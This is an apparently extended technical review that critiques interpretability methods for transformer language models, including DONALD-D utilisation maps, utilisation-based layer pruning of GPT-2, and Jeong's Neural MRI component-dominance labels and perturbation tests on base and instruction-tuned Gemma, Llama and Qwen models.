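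The tensor also cannot show which way something flows. Changes of 0.4 and 0.1 give the same matrix as changes of −0.4 and −0.1, because every entry is a product of two changes.

The more basic difficulty is that the difference between two tokens' vectors doesn't measure the information transferred between them. Before the first attention sublayer, no information has moved between tokens, but their vectors already differ, so a map of these vectors would show flow. Conversely, if attention copies information from one token to the next, their vectors may become more alike, which would reduce the measured flow.

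### What the maps show

Fabian's January version compared the mean utilisation of four models on one example text. A later version repeated the comparison on the first sentence of the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English texts.

| Model | How it processes text | Mean utilisation, January | Mean utilisation, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Reads the whole text at once | 50.63% | 48.42% |
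| Longformer | Like BERT, with attention adapted to long texts | 54.94% | 60.91% |
| GPT-2 | Reads from left to right | 40.90% | 51.85% |
| PEGASUS | Reads the whole text, then writes from left to right | 56.18% | 51.43% |

GPT-2 moved from last place to second, and PEGASUS from first to third. GPT-2's mean rose by 11 points, almost as much as the 12-point gap between the highest and lowest models in the later version. Some of this may come from changes to the method or the models rather than the text, but a ranking based on one sentence is not reliable.

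Flow also differs between layers of the same model. In the later version, GPT-2 had strong token-to-token flow in every layer for the first five tokens. For later tokens, only layers 8 to 19 of its 24 layers showed much flow. Fabian found a similar profile when averaging over many texts from the Brown corpus, so it doesn't depend on one sentence. Utilisation in that average was 55.42% in layer 13 but below 4% in layers 3 to 6 and 21 to 24.

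The result may still depend on one token. Suppose the first token has a massive activation of 250 in one of its 1,024 units, which adds about 0.24 to its average. If the averages of five tokens are 0.24, 0.01, −0.02, 0.02 and 0, rescaling turns them into 1, 0.12, 0, 0.15 and 0.08. Without the first token, the other four would become 0.75, 0, 1 and 0.5. An extreme first token would create a large step at the start of the text and flatten the differences after it, and averaging over neighbouring cells would spread the step over several tokens. This could explain part of the pattern in GPT-2. Leaving out the first token before rescaling would test this explanation.

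Fabian also drew maps of GPT-2 for one, two and three sentences (26, 75 and 123 tokens), and found that the flow in the middle layers weakened as the text got longer. Fabian suggests this happens because each vector takes in the whole text so far, which makes neighbouring tokens more similar and reduces the measured flow between them.

The explanation also cannot account for changes in the first sentence's columns of the map. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its hidden states for the first 26 tokens are the same whether or not more sentences follow. If those columns change, the cause must be either the averaging at the end of the sentence or the rescaling, since later tokens can change a layer's minimum and maximum.

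The January version also reported that maps differ within pairs of texts that test how a model resolves pronouns or detects metaphors. Some difference is almost inevitable, because the two texts in a pair contain different words. Attributing the difference to the pronoun or the metaphor would require many such pairs, and many control pairs in which a similar change of wording does not affect the reference or the meaning. The later version leaves linguistic uses to future research.

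### A quantity that GPT-2 never reads

The averaging in the first step causes a more serious problem for GPT-2. Every component in GPT-2 receives the residual stream through layer normalisation, which first subtracts the vector's mean. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (101, 102, 103) both become (−1, 0, 1), so the next component receives the same input from either vector. The TransformerLens documentation page *further comments* concludes that the mean of a residual stream vector "never matters".

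This mean is the number DONALD-D extracts from each vector, so its map of GPT-2's residual stream shows a quantity that cannot affect any later computation.

One can even remove this mean without changing the model's predictions. According to the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, TransformerLens' standard processing centres the weights that write to the residual stream. In a GPT-2 with centred weights, the mean would be zero for every layer and token, apart from rounding errors. DONALD-D would then have nothing to draw, or would stretch the rounding errors to fill the range from 0 to 1.

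Conversely, adding 100 to every entry of the vector that GPT-2 uses to mark the third position would make the third token stand out in every row of the map, but the predictions would again stay the same apart from rounding.

The mean could still be a useful indicator. Components affect it as a by-product of their other output, so it might vary with something that matters. But this would need evidence, such as the map predicting the effect of an intervention.

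The objection applies fully only to models that subtract the mean before each component. The top row of GPT-2's map may be an exception because, as *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) points out, software libraries often list the last hidden state after the final normalisation. That normalisation ends with a learned scale and shift, and the output matrix is applied directly to the result, so the mean of this row can affect the prediction. This mean is also a different quantity from the means in the rows below.

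BERT and Longformer normalise after each component instead of before it, so their later components can read the mean too. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. In all these models, the mean is one direction out of several hundred or several thousand, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be the most informative.

Fabian acknowledges that reducing each vector to its mean may hide changes in individual units, and suggests a three-dimensional version that keeps the units separate. If the third axis were the list of units, the result would depend on their order, which is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, and the weights to match, would change the difference between unit 5 and unit 6 without changing what the model computes. A better option would be to compute a structure tensor for each unit and add up the tensors. The term for change along the tokens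 would then be the squared distance between neighbouring vectors, which doesn't depend on the order of the units. However, a few massive activations might dominate the sum.

### Pruning layers with low utilisation

In January, Fabian proposed removing layers with low utilisation to make models smaller and faster, but ran no pruning or intervention test. If a layer and the one after it both add nothing to the stream, the hidden state does not change between layers, so dₗ is 0 and U is 1, the highest possible score. DONALD-D would therefore rate the most obvious layer to remove as fully used, though averaging with cells further away might lower the score somewhat.

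Block Influence, an established pruning score, ranks such a layer the other way round. It compares the vector x that enters a layer with the vector x′ that leaves it:

BI = 1 − average of (x · x′) / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖)

A layer that copies its input scores 0 and is removed first. But this more sensible score can also fail. In *Output-Aware Block Influence*, Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) removed the eight lowest-scoring layers from the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B, and average accuracy on a set of language tasks fell from 60.0% to 31.3%. These included some of the layers between about 20 and 28, which hardly turn the vector. Removing just one layer from this group made the model up to 20 times worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, so a small change inside one layer can evidently matter a great deal later on. When the team instead scored layers by estimating how each one's change would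 carry through to the final layer and comparing the vectors there, accuracy fell only to 50.6%.

The later version of Fabian's work includes a pruning test on the 24-layer GPT-2. Fabian used 15% of the Brown corpus to score the layers and removed those that scored below a chosen threshold. Fabian then trained the pruned model for one pass through another 70% of the corpus, using both the text and the full model's predictions, and tested it on the remaining 15%.

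| Layers kept | Utilisation threshold | Loss of performance | Increase in speed | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 19.1% | 74% | 43% |
| 11 | 30% | 18.9% | 107% | 46% |
| 10 | 40% | 20.2% | 124% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 19.5% | 262% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.7% | 535% | 75% |

Fabian calls the 19% loss of performance moderate. The figure is the relative increase in average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. Because this scale is logarithmic, 19% is a bigger loss than it sounds. If the full model's value were 3.5, for example, a 19% increase would raise it to about 4.2, and perplexity would almost double, from 33 to 64.

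The loss was also practically the same with three layers as with twelve. Fabian concludes that GPT-2 has large groups of redundant layers. But the nine layers that only the twelve-layer model had kept had utilisation between 28% and 49%, and the three-layer model did no worse without them. This is hard to explain if utilisation measures how much the model needs a layer. Another possibility is that the additional training brought every pruned model to about the same level, whichever layers it had kept.

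Fabian reports no comparison that would separate these explanations, such as removing the same number of layers at random, removing the layers with the highest utilisation, or giving the full model the same additional training. The test also gives little information about individual layers, because even the mildest pruning in the table removes half of the model.

DONALD-D gives GPT-2's first seven layers low scores, but the influence of the first MLP in Zhang and Nanda's experiments is a reason to doubt that these layers are dispensable. In the newer models that Lemoi and colleagues tested, removing a single early layer could raise perplexity more than a hundredfold. Removing each of GPT-2's 24 layers in turn, without retraining, would directly test whether the damage rises with utilisation.

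## Component dominance: measuring reliance on attention or MLPs

Activation maps and causal traces describe one model on one prompt. To compare models, Jeong summarizes each model's scans in a profile that includes its component dominance, "the characteristic ratio of reliance on MLP versus attention computation". A reliable ratio would be useful, for example, when correcting facts in a model. Many methods for doing this change MLP weights, because researchers traced factual recall to MLPs in GPT models. If another model recalled facts mainly through attention, those methods might change the wrong weights.

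### Three models, three profiles

Jeong scanned Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B in the fMRI and DTI modes, using prompts for factual recall, logical reasoning and creative writing.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 28 | 36 |
| Activation profile (fMRI mode) | Diffuse: even across layers | Front-loaded: highest in blocks.0.mlp and blocks.1.mlp, little elsewhere | Peaked: highest in early MLPs, with a second, weaker rise in the middle layers |
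| Causal importance (DTI mode) | Roughly equal for MLPs and attention | blocks.0.mlp, 0.997 | blocks.0.attn, 1.000 |
| Critical pathways | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Jeong's label | Balanced | MLP-dominant | Attention-dominant |

Jeong regards these as three qualitatively different ways of processing information, much as birds, bats and insects fly with different kinds of wings. According to the paper, the DTI scans confirm and deepen the distinctions in the fMRI scans. This holds for Llama, where the first MLP stands out in both. In Qwen, early MLPs are brightest on the activation map, but an attention sublayer is the most important component in the DTI scan, so Qwen would also have counted as MLP-dominant on the fMRI scans alone.

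The published numbers are not enough to calculate a ratio. Jeong gives one importance score each for Llama and Qwen, none for Gemma, and no scores for the components that came second. It is also unclear which prompt produced the scores. Jeong describes three types of prompt for this comparison, but also says that all the case studies used "The capital of France is". The prompt matters because a model may rely on different components for different tasks. In GPT-2 small, for instance, attention heads copy the right name in the task with two names.

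Scores of 0.997 and 1.000 may also be close to the top of a scale that hides differences. Suppose importance is the share of the right answer's probability that disappears when the program disturbs a component:

importance = 1 − (probability after the disturbance / probability before)

If the probability starts at 50%, a component scores 0.998 when disturbing it reduces the probability to 0.1%, and 1.000 after rounding when disturbing it reduces the probability to 0.01%. The scores are almost identical even though the second probability is ten times lower, so several components in the same model could score close to 1. In Jeong's later ablations, one component in Llama and one in Qwen did far more damage than the others tested, which makes a near tie less likely in those two models.

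### Four ways to compute a ratio

Neither the part of Jeong's paper about Neural MRI nor *Neural MRI Scanner* gives a formula for component dominance. The four formulas below are reconstructions of what the ratio could mean, and none comes from Jeong. In them, a and m are the vectors that an attention sublayer and an MLP add to the residual stream, I is a component's causal importance, and u is the row of the output matrix for the right answer. Each sum or maximum covers all layers.

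size share = Σ‖m‖ / (Σ‖m‖ + Σ‖a‖)

summed importance share = Σ I(m) / (Σ I(m) + Σ I(a))

peak importance share = max I(m) / (max I(m) + max I(a))

direct logit share = Σ|m · u| / (Σ|m · u| + Σ|a · u|)

Each share runs from 0, when the model relies only on attention, to 1, when it relies only on MLPs. A score of 0.5 means the two are balanced. To see how much the choice matters, consider an invented model with two layers:

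| Component | Size of output | Causal importance | Direct contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocks.0.attn | 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| blocks.0.mlp | 40 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| blocks.1.attn | 20 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| blocks.1.mlp | 30 | 0.05 | −1.0 |

The MLPs account for 70 of the 100 units of size, so the size share is 0.70. The most important component is an MLP, and the peak importance share is 0.9/1.5 = 0.60. But the importances add up to 1.10 for the attention sublayers and only 0.95 for the MLPs, so the summed importance share is 0.46. The direct logit share is lower still, at 1.2/4.3 = 0.28. The same model is therefore MLP-dominant by the first two measures and attention-dominant by the last two.

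A DTI map also has a separate score for each token, so the program must combine each component's scores into one before applying either importance formula. Taking the highest score favours components that matter a lot at one token, while adding the scores favours components that matter a little at many.

Of the four measures, the size share has the closest published precedent. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) plots the size of the attention output relative to the MLP output by depth in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. Attention outputs were larger in the first few layers and MLP outputs were larger later, although attention's share rose again in GPT-2's last layer. In all 11 models measured, the MLP outputs grew with depth and peaked in the final layers. If other models are similar, a size share over the whole model would mostly reflect the late MLPs.

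Llama shows the reverse profile in Jeong's scans, with the largest MLP activations in the first two layers. Lad and colleagues did not test Llama, so it may really be different, but massive activations on the first token could also produce this pattern. Gemma's even profile may also have a technical cause, because Gemma-2 models normalise each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, which makes it less likely that one component writes a much larger vector than another.

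There is also evidence that size is a poor guide to what a model needs. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared several ways of ranking layers. Their measure of necessity was the rise in the model's error when the program skips a layer:

necessity = loss without the layer − loss of the full model

In transformers, rankings by activation size agreed better with how much fine-tuning changes each layer's weights. In every transformer with up to 14 billion parameters that Abbes and colleagues tested, the layers that changed most in fine-tuning tended to be those whose removal harmed the model least. They ranked whole layers, so their result does not directly rule out using a size share for sublayers. But it suggests that the fMRI and DTI modes could often rank a model's parts quite differently, as they did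 in Qwen.

The summed importance share counts overlapping effects more than once, which is also why Gemma's three recovery scores add up to more than 1. The sum can favour whichever component type has many small scores, including scores that are only noise. The peak share avoids this but uses only two components.

The direct logit share needs absolute values because contributions can be negative. In the invented model, the MLPs together subtract 0.8 from the logit, and a share of a negative total would make no sense. The measure also leaves out indirect effects, so it gives blocks.0.mlp only 0.2 even though disturbing that component does the most damage.

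Jeong quotes only the highest scores, so the peak share is probably the closest measure to the one Jeong used to label Llama and Qwen. Publishing all the importance scores would let readers calculate both the peak and summed shares and see whether the labels depend on which is used.

### Why the first layer stands out

Both of Jeong's clear labels are based on a component in block 0, which is a problem because the first layer is unusually important in almost any transformer.

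Lad and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and ran the language models on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm. Intervening on the first layer ruined the models' predictions, spreading them thinly over many words rather than concentrating them on one wrong word.

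They conclude that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding matrix than a normal layer. Later layers learned to work with vectors that the first layer had already transformed, so if the program skips it, they all receive input unlike anything in training. The first layer also begins to combine nearby tokens, so without it the rest of the model has less information about the immediate context.

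Abbes and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why early layers in general should matter more. For a small disturbance, they approximate the effect of removing layer l as:

effect ≈ g · (I + J_L) … (I + J_{l+1}) f_l

Here f_l is the layer's output, and g describes how the loss responds to the final residual stream. I is the identity matrix, not importance, and each J describes how a later layer's output changes with its input. The effect of removing an early layer therefore passes through more factors than the effect of removing a late one. If each later layer enlarged a disturbance by 5%, for example, a disturbance from the first of 28 layers would grow to about 3.7 times its original size, and one from the third-to-last layer to only 1.1 times.

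Abbes and colleagues note that later layers can shrink, rotate or cancel a disturbance instead of enlarging it. The formula is also least accurate for the first layer, because removing that layer is not a small change. Their measurements still show the expected pattern, often with a sharp peak in necessity at layer 0. When they left layer 0 out of the rankings, the opposition between necessary layers and layers that change in fine-tuning became weaker but did not disappear.

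If a transformer's most important component is usually in the first layer, a label based on the peak mainly reflects whether attention or the MLP matters more in that layer. Llama and Qwen may really differ in this, but the label would be weak evidence about the other 27 layers of Llama or the other 35 of Qwen. A model could depend on its first MLP to process the embeddings and then rely mostly on attention in later layers.

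The order of the two sublayers also favors attention in this comparison. In Llama and Qwen, the first MLP reads the output of the first attention sublayer, so disturbing the attention sublayer also changes the MLP's input. The score for blocks.0.attn therefore includes some damage that occurs in blocks.0.mlp, while disturbing the MLP has no effect on the attention sublayer before it. Pythia models run the two sublayers in parallel, so the first MLP's input depends only on the current token and the asymmetry does not arise.

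A simple check would be to calculate dominance with and without block 0, as Abbes and colleagues did for their layer rankings. If Llama remained MLP-dominant and Qwen attention-dominant without block 0, the labels would describe the models much better.

### Independent tests of Llama and Qwen

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, provide the closest independent comparison. They studied 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 factual statements that the model in question could complete correctly. Like Jeong, they wanted to know whether attention or MLPs matter more. They looked only at the last token of the subject, which would be "France" in Jeong's prompt, and applied three tests:

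1. **Restoration.** The program adds noise to the subject's vectors, then restores the clean output of one sublayer and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.
2. **Severing.** The program restores a clean state in the noisy run but holds one type of sublayer at its corrupted output. If the recovery disappears, the restored information was travelling through that sublayer.
3. **Knockout.** The program adds no noise. It sets the outputs of one type of sublayer to zero in five consecutive layers, and measures what share of the model's 50 most likely next tokens still relate to the subject.

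The four models in the main comparison gave these results. The severing figures are for the layers where each type of sublayer had its most concentrated effect.

| Model | Restoration points to | Recovery lost by severing attention | Recovery lost by severing MLPs | Knockout points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLPs | 31.32% | 69.52% | Early MLPs |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Early MLPs | 10.82% | 89.40% | Early MLPs |
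| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Early attention | 8.25% | 83.55% | Early attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Early attention | −0.14% | 83.60% | Early attention |

Restoration and knockout support Jeong's description of Qwen, and the DeepSeek model built on Qwen behaves the same way. But severing the MLPs damages Qwen about ten times as much as severing attention.

Choe and colleagues explain the conflict by arguing that severing underestimates attention. If one attention route is blocked, information can reach its destination by another, whereas an MLP works on each token alone and has no alternative route. They therefore trust the knockout test more. Another possibility is that early attention in Qwen prepares information that the MLPs then use. Restoring attention would help a great deal, mostly through the MLPs. Qwen would depend on both, and calling either one dominant would be misleading.

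One simple version of this idea is that attention joins the pieces of a subject that spans several tokens. Choe and colleagues tested a related hypothesis by repeating the restoration experiment with single-token subjects. Qwen still showed stronger effects in early attention than the GPT models did, so joining the pieces cannot be the whole explanation.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B, which Jeong also scanned, are harder to reconcile with the label "MLP-dominant" because two tests in the same study disagree. In the restoration test, the model's early MLPs played the major role and its attention sublayers showed no clear effect. In the knockout test, blocking early attention caused a clear drop, and Choe and colleagues infer that the model recalls facts mainly in early attention. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, both tests pointed to early MLPs.

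There is also a difference in location. Choe and colleagues measured how concentrated each type of effect was with the Gini coefficient, a statistic that economists use for inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2L Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here x is the effect in each of the L layers. With four layers, effects of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 0, and effects of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attention effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer, whereas Jeong found that it peaked in the first layer of the 3-billion-parameter version.

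Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed all the attention heads in layer 0 of three Qwen2.5 models and tested each model on the facts it knew from a set of 493. Accuracy fell by 97.2% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 92.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 36.4% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, whose most important head was in layer 4. The 3-billion-parameter model that Jeong scanned is between the sizes of the two models that depended most on layer 0, so Jeong's result for blocks.0.attn is consistent with these findings.

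Layer 0 was important for more than facts. In the task with two names, removing the most important head, which was in layer 0, reduced the logit difference by 89.6% in the 7-billion-parameter model and made the 1.5-billion-parameter model prefer the wrong name. This is what one would expect if Qwen's first attention sublayer does general preparatory work. However, Venkatesh did not remove any MLPs, so the results show that Qwen relies on its first attention sublayer, but not whether it relies on that sublayer more than on its first MLP.

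Two other comparisons give MLPs a larger role in Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced factual recall in four models, including Qwen and Dream, a model that started from Qwen's weights and generates text by filling in masked tokens. In all four, the main early site was in the MLPs at the last subject token. Early attention also contributed in Qwen and Dream, but less than the MLPs. A later site, at the position where the model gives its answer, relied mostly on attention. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used a gradient-based approximation of activation patching and found both early MLPs and early attention active at the subject tokens in every language model it tested. Dominance may therefore depend on the tokens examined as well as the model.

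Attention also matters a good deal in Llama models. *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* tested this by making one attention layer at a time use a single randomly chosen token instead of a weighted mixture of tokens.

The 2026 paper, which is mainly about running models with less memory traffic, reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama was extremely sensitive to this only in its first layer, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was most sensitive in its middle layers. The DeepSeek model has 28 layers, so it is probably the version built on Qwen. If so, the pattern for the two families is the reverse of what Jeong's labels suggest.

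This test measures how widely attention is spread as well as how important it is. A head that puts 95% of its attention on one token will usually pick that token and lose little, while a head that spreads its attention over 100 tokens loses almost all the information it would have gathered. Llama's first layer may be sensitive partly because its attention is widely spread.

*First Attentions Last* (2025) also found that removing a model's first attention block increased its perplexity far more than removing a later one. The gradient at the first block was about six times the average of later blocks in one comparison and about seven times in another, so the model's error was much more sensitive to changes there.

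Measured dominance also depends on the size of the part that researchers remove. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) masked individual neurons and found that masking a few critical ones, mostly where MLPs write their output, could cripple a model's language abilities. Masking even the top-ranked attention neurons caused only mild damage. Single-neuron tests would thus tend to make models look MLP-dominant, even if removing a whole attention sublayer would be disastrous.

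### Whether architecture explains the difference

Jeong describes the three models as three architectures, each with its own signature. But the comparison includes only one model per family, and the models also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods.

Venkatesh attributes Qwen's dependence on a few heads to grouped-query attention, a design that saves memory by making several heads share keys and values. Keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values are the information it copies from them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 heads share two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects six heads. All three Qwen models lost at least 80% of their accuracy on facts after a single ablation, while the Pythia models, whose heads each have their own keys and values, needed between 4 and 135 ablations to lose as much.

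Grouped-query attention could plausibly explain why the damage is concentrated in few heads, but it does not explain why some models rely on attention more than MLPs. Llama models also use it, yet Choe and colleagues traced recall in two of them to early MLPs. They also compared MLP width, number of heads, tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently separated the models that relied on attention from the rest. They suspect that a combination of design choices and training is responsible. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

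### Baseline bias

A perfectly defined ratio still would not show whether a model is healthy, because that judgment depends on the baseline. Jeong chose Gemma as the healthy baseline before comparing it with the other two models. Compared with Gemma's even activity, Llama's concentration in two MLPs looks pathological. If Llama were the baseline, its concentration would look efficient and Gemma's even activity wasteful. Jeong calls this baseline bias and compares it to the difficulty of defining a normal brain when people's brains differ with their abilities.

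Medicine deals with this by measuring many healthy people and establishing a normal range. No such range exists for models yet, and three models are far too few to create one. Suppose a score counts as abnormal when it lies more than two standard deviations from the average. In a sample of n models, no member can be further from the average than:

(n − 1) / √n standard deviations

With three models the limit is about 1.15, so none could count as abnormal, however strange it was. At least six models would be needed for one to cross the threshold, and a useful range would need many more.

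Jeong's answer is to stop labelling models as normal or abnormal and to describe them along four dimensions:

- activation concentration, from diffuse to focused
- processing depth, from shallow to deep
- circuit density, from sparse to dense
- component dominance, from MLP to attention

A difference is then meaningful only when compared with the model's own expected behaviour, for example before and after fine-tuning, or with a well-defined population of models from the same family.

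This removes the arbitrary choice of a healthy model, but Jeong does not give a formula for any of the four dimensions, though the Gini coefficient could serve for activation concentration. The dimensions may also be harder to interpret than their names suggest. Llama has the most focused activations of the three models but also the most critical pathways, while Gemma has the most diffuse activations and the fewest critical pathways. The two dimensions could capture different properties, or the pattern could be an artefact of massive activations in one scan or of the unstated threshold in the other.

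Jeong describes Llama's processing depth as front-loaded, but Abbes and colleagues found that necessity was concentrated in the early layers of transformers generally. By that measure, front-loading is typical and doesn't set Llama apart.

Reliance on attention or MLPs can also vary with size within a model family. Among the Qwen2.5 models Venkatesh tested, dependence on the first attention sublayer rose from moderate at 0.5 billion parameters to near-total at 1.5 billion. In the knockout test by Choe and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B relied on early attention, while the 1B and 8B Llama models relied on early MLPs. A reference range for a family would therefore have to account for size, and it would hold only for one formula, one kind of intervention and one set of prompts.

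## Diagnosis and prediction: the perturbation tests

Neural MRI turns its scans into a written report, as a radiologist does. Jeong also claims that scans of a base model can predict the effects of instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The evidence comes from perturbation tests, which disable or distort one component at a time and check whether the model's most likely next token changes.

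### The report and its grades

The report has three parts. "Findings" lists what each scan mode measured, and "Impression" interprets it. In Jeong's sample report, the impression is that the activations fit normal factual recall and the weight statistics are within the expected ranges. "Recommendation" proposes follow-up tests, which in the sample are a comparison with adversarial versions of the prompt and a deeper DTI trace of one layer.

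The software also gives each finding one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Within expected parameters for the architecture and type of model | None |
| Mild | A deviation the model can tolerate | Monitor |
| Moderate | Likely to reduce output quality in some contexts | Investigate further |
| Severe | Significant damage to structure or function | Intervene |

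Every grade depends on reference ranges that do not exist yet, so the "expected ranges" in the sample report are not based on measurements. Jeong had the same problem in an earlier experiment, a survival simulation with 720 AI agents. The simulation showed that Mistral's model was more reactive than Anthropic's Haiku, but not whether either was unusual for a model of its kind.

A set of standard test prompts has the same problem. The prompts cover factual recall, reasoning, ambiguous instructions and adversarial inputs, and each has a defined normal response. In Jeong's example, a model triggers an alert if it activates layers 2–4 during factual recall instead of the expected layers 8–11, which are the last four layers of a model with GPT-2's dimensions. Llama-3.2-3B's activation peaks in the first two MLPs, so it would probably trigger the alert even when it recalls the fact correctly.

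Jeong scanned Gemma-2-2B to establish what a healthy model looks like. T1 and fMRI were graded "Normal", T2 "Warning", and DTI and FLAIR "Notable". "Warning" and "Notable" are not on the four-grade scale, so it is unclear how serious they are. Jeong concludes that Gemma is healthy and explains the three flags as normal for its architecture or size, but scanning a single model cannot show what is normal for models of that size.

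### Thirty perturbations of Gemma

To avoid baseline bias, Jeong next compared Gemma with itself. Jeong applied Neural MRI's three perturbations (zeroing, doubling and averaging) to ten components, the attention and MLP sublayers of five layers. None of the 30 perturbations changed Gemma's top prediction for "The capital of France is". The largest logit change, ΔL = −0.91, came from zeroing blocks.20.mlp.

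Jeong concludes that Gemma processes information redundantly and has no single point of failure. But the test covered only 10 of Gemma's 52 components, so it can't rule out a single point of failure among the other 42. Self-repair by later components could also hide the importance of the 10 it tested.

Gemma's unchanged prediction was "a", with a probability of 20.7%. A model that always continued "is" with "a", whatever the country, would also have passed all 30 tests. The result is evidence that Gemma consistently predicts a common word, but it gives little information about whether its recall of facts about France is stable.

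Jeong later raises a related concern that an unchanging answer may be a sign of rigidity rather than robustness. He proposes measuring stability and flexibility separately. Damaging a component gives the model no new information, so this test can only measure stability. Measuring flexibility would require changing the prompt in a way that should change the answer.

The logit change is also hard to interpret. Zeroing blocks.20.mlp raised the probability of "a" from 20.7% to 24.7%. If ΔL is the change in the logit of "a", that logit fell while its probability rose. This is possible, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits:

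change in log-odds = ln(0.247/0.753) − ln(0.207/0.793) ≈ +0.23

The other tokens' logits must therefore have fallen even more, by about 1.14 in aggregate. The most influential of the 30 perturbations made Gemma slightly more confident in its answer.

Larger models may also commonly pass this kind of test. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed part or all of individual weight matrices and used another model to score the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the language loss that can follow brain damage. Models with about 1 billion parameters developed a wide range of symptoms. At 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when the team damaged several layers at once.

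### Six models before and after tuning

Jeong's main experiment compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen on the same prompt. Jeong applied 24 perturbations to each model, three for each of eight components, and also ran causal tracing on each. For base Gemma, Jeong cites the earlier result of 0 changes in 30.

| Model family | Base: top token | Base: changed predictions | Tuned: top token | Tuned: changed predictions | Jeong's label |
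|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | "a", 20.7% | 0 of 30 | "Paris", 20.2% | 8 of 24 | Degradation |
| Llama-3.2-3B | "Paris", 24.4% | 4 of 24 | "Paris", 69.8% | 2 of 24 | Improvement |
| Qwen2.5-3B | "Paris", 45.1% | 3 of 24 | "Paris", 51.1% | 3 of 24 | Immutability |

Jeong explains all three patterns with one principle. If the base model lacks the circuit for recalling the fact, tuning has to build one, and the new circuit is fragile. If the circuit exists but is weak, tuning strengthens it, and if it is already strong, tuning leaves it mostly unchanged.

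The Gemma case fits this principle poorly. Jeong says tuning created new recall circuits around block 22, but in the causal trace of base Gemma, blocks.22.mlp already had the highest recovery score (0.767) for the difference between France and Poland. If that score reflects knowledge of countries, as Jeong argues, the base model already had the circuit. It may just have been more likely to produce a different kind of sentence, such as "The capital of France is a beautiful city".

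The principle also makes little use of the scans, because Jeong sorts the base models by whether they predict "Paris" and how confidently, which anyone can check by running the prompt once.

### What a changed prediction measures

Whether a perturbation changes the top token depends on the size of the disturbance and on how far ahead the top token was to begin with. That lead, or margin, is the difference between the two highest logits:

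margin = logit(top token) − logit(runner-up) = ln(p_top / p_runner-up)

Tuned Llama gives "Paris" 69.8%, so no other token can have more than 30.2%, and the margin is at least ln(0.698/0.302) ≈ 0.84. Base Llama gives "Paris" 24.4%. If its runner-up had 20%, the margin would be only 0.20. A perturbation that reduced the margin by 0.5 would then change the base model's prediction but not the tuned model's. Two of Llama's vulnerabilities, at blocks.5.attn and blocks.24.mlp, disappeared after tuning. This may be only because the margin grew, and the components may matter as much as before.

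The number of changes is also small. If the 24 perturbations were independent trials, Fisher's exact test would give p ≈ 0.67 for Llama's 4 changes against 2, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because the perturbations are not independent. They all use one prompt and only eight components, and zeroing a component is similar to replacing its output by the mean. A new set of prompts could easily reverse the order.

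Gemma's 8 changes against 0 are much less likely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0007 under the same assumption), but the two versions started with different top predictions. A change meant that another token replaced "Paris" in the tuned model or "a" in the base model.

When tuned Gemma's prediction changed, the new top token was a colon or a pair of asterisks. Jeong interprets this as chat formatting interfering with factual recall. But two asterisks usually open bold text in a chatbot's reply, so the model may have been about to write "Paris" in bold, and a colon could come just before the answer. Letting the model write a few more tokens would show whether it had lost the fact or only changed the formatting. Using the chat format that the tuned models saw in training would also help, since a bare sentence fragment is an unusual input for them.

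Jeong says the tuned Gemma's recall is on a "knife edge" because a ΔL of only +0.042 was enough to change the prediction. If ΔL is again the change in the top token's logit, the logit of "Paris" rose, and its rival's logit must have risen by more. We can't tell from ΔL how much more.

Neural MRI already computes more informative measures. According to *Neural MRI Scanner*, the perturbation engine reports the logit shift and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution of next tokens has changed:

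KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability before the perturbation and q is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. KL is zero if nothing changes and grows with the size of the shift, whether or not the top token changes. Comparing KL values before and after tuning would distinguish a change in the components' influence from a change in the margin.

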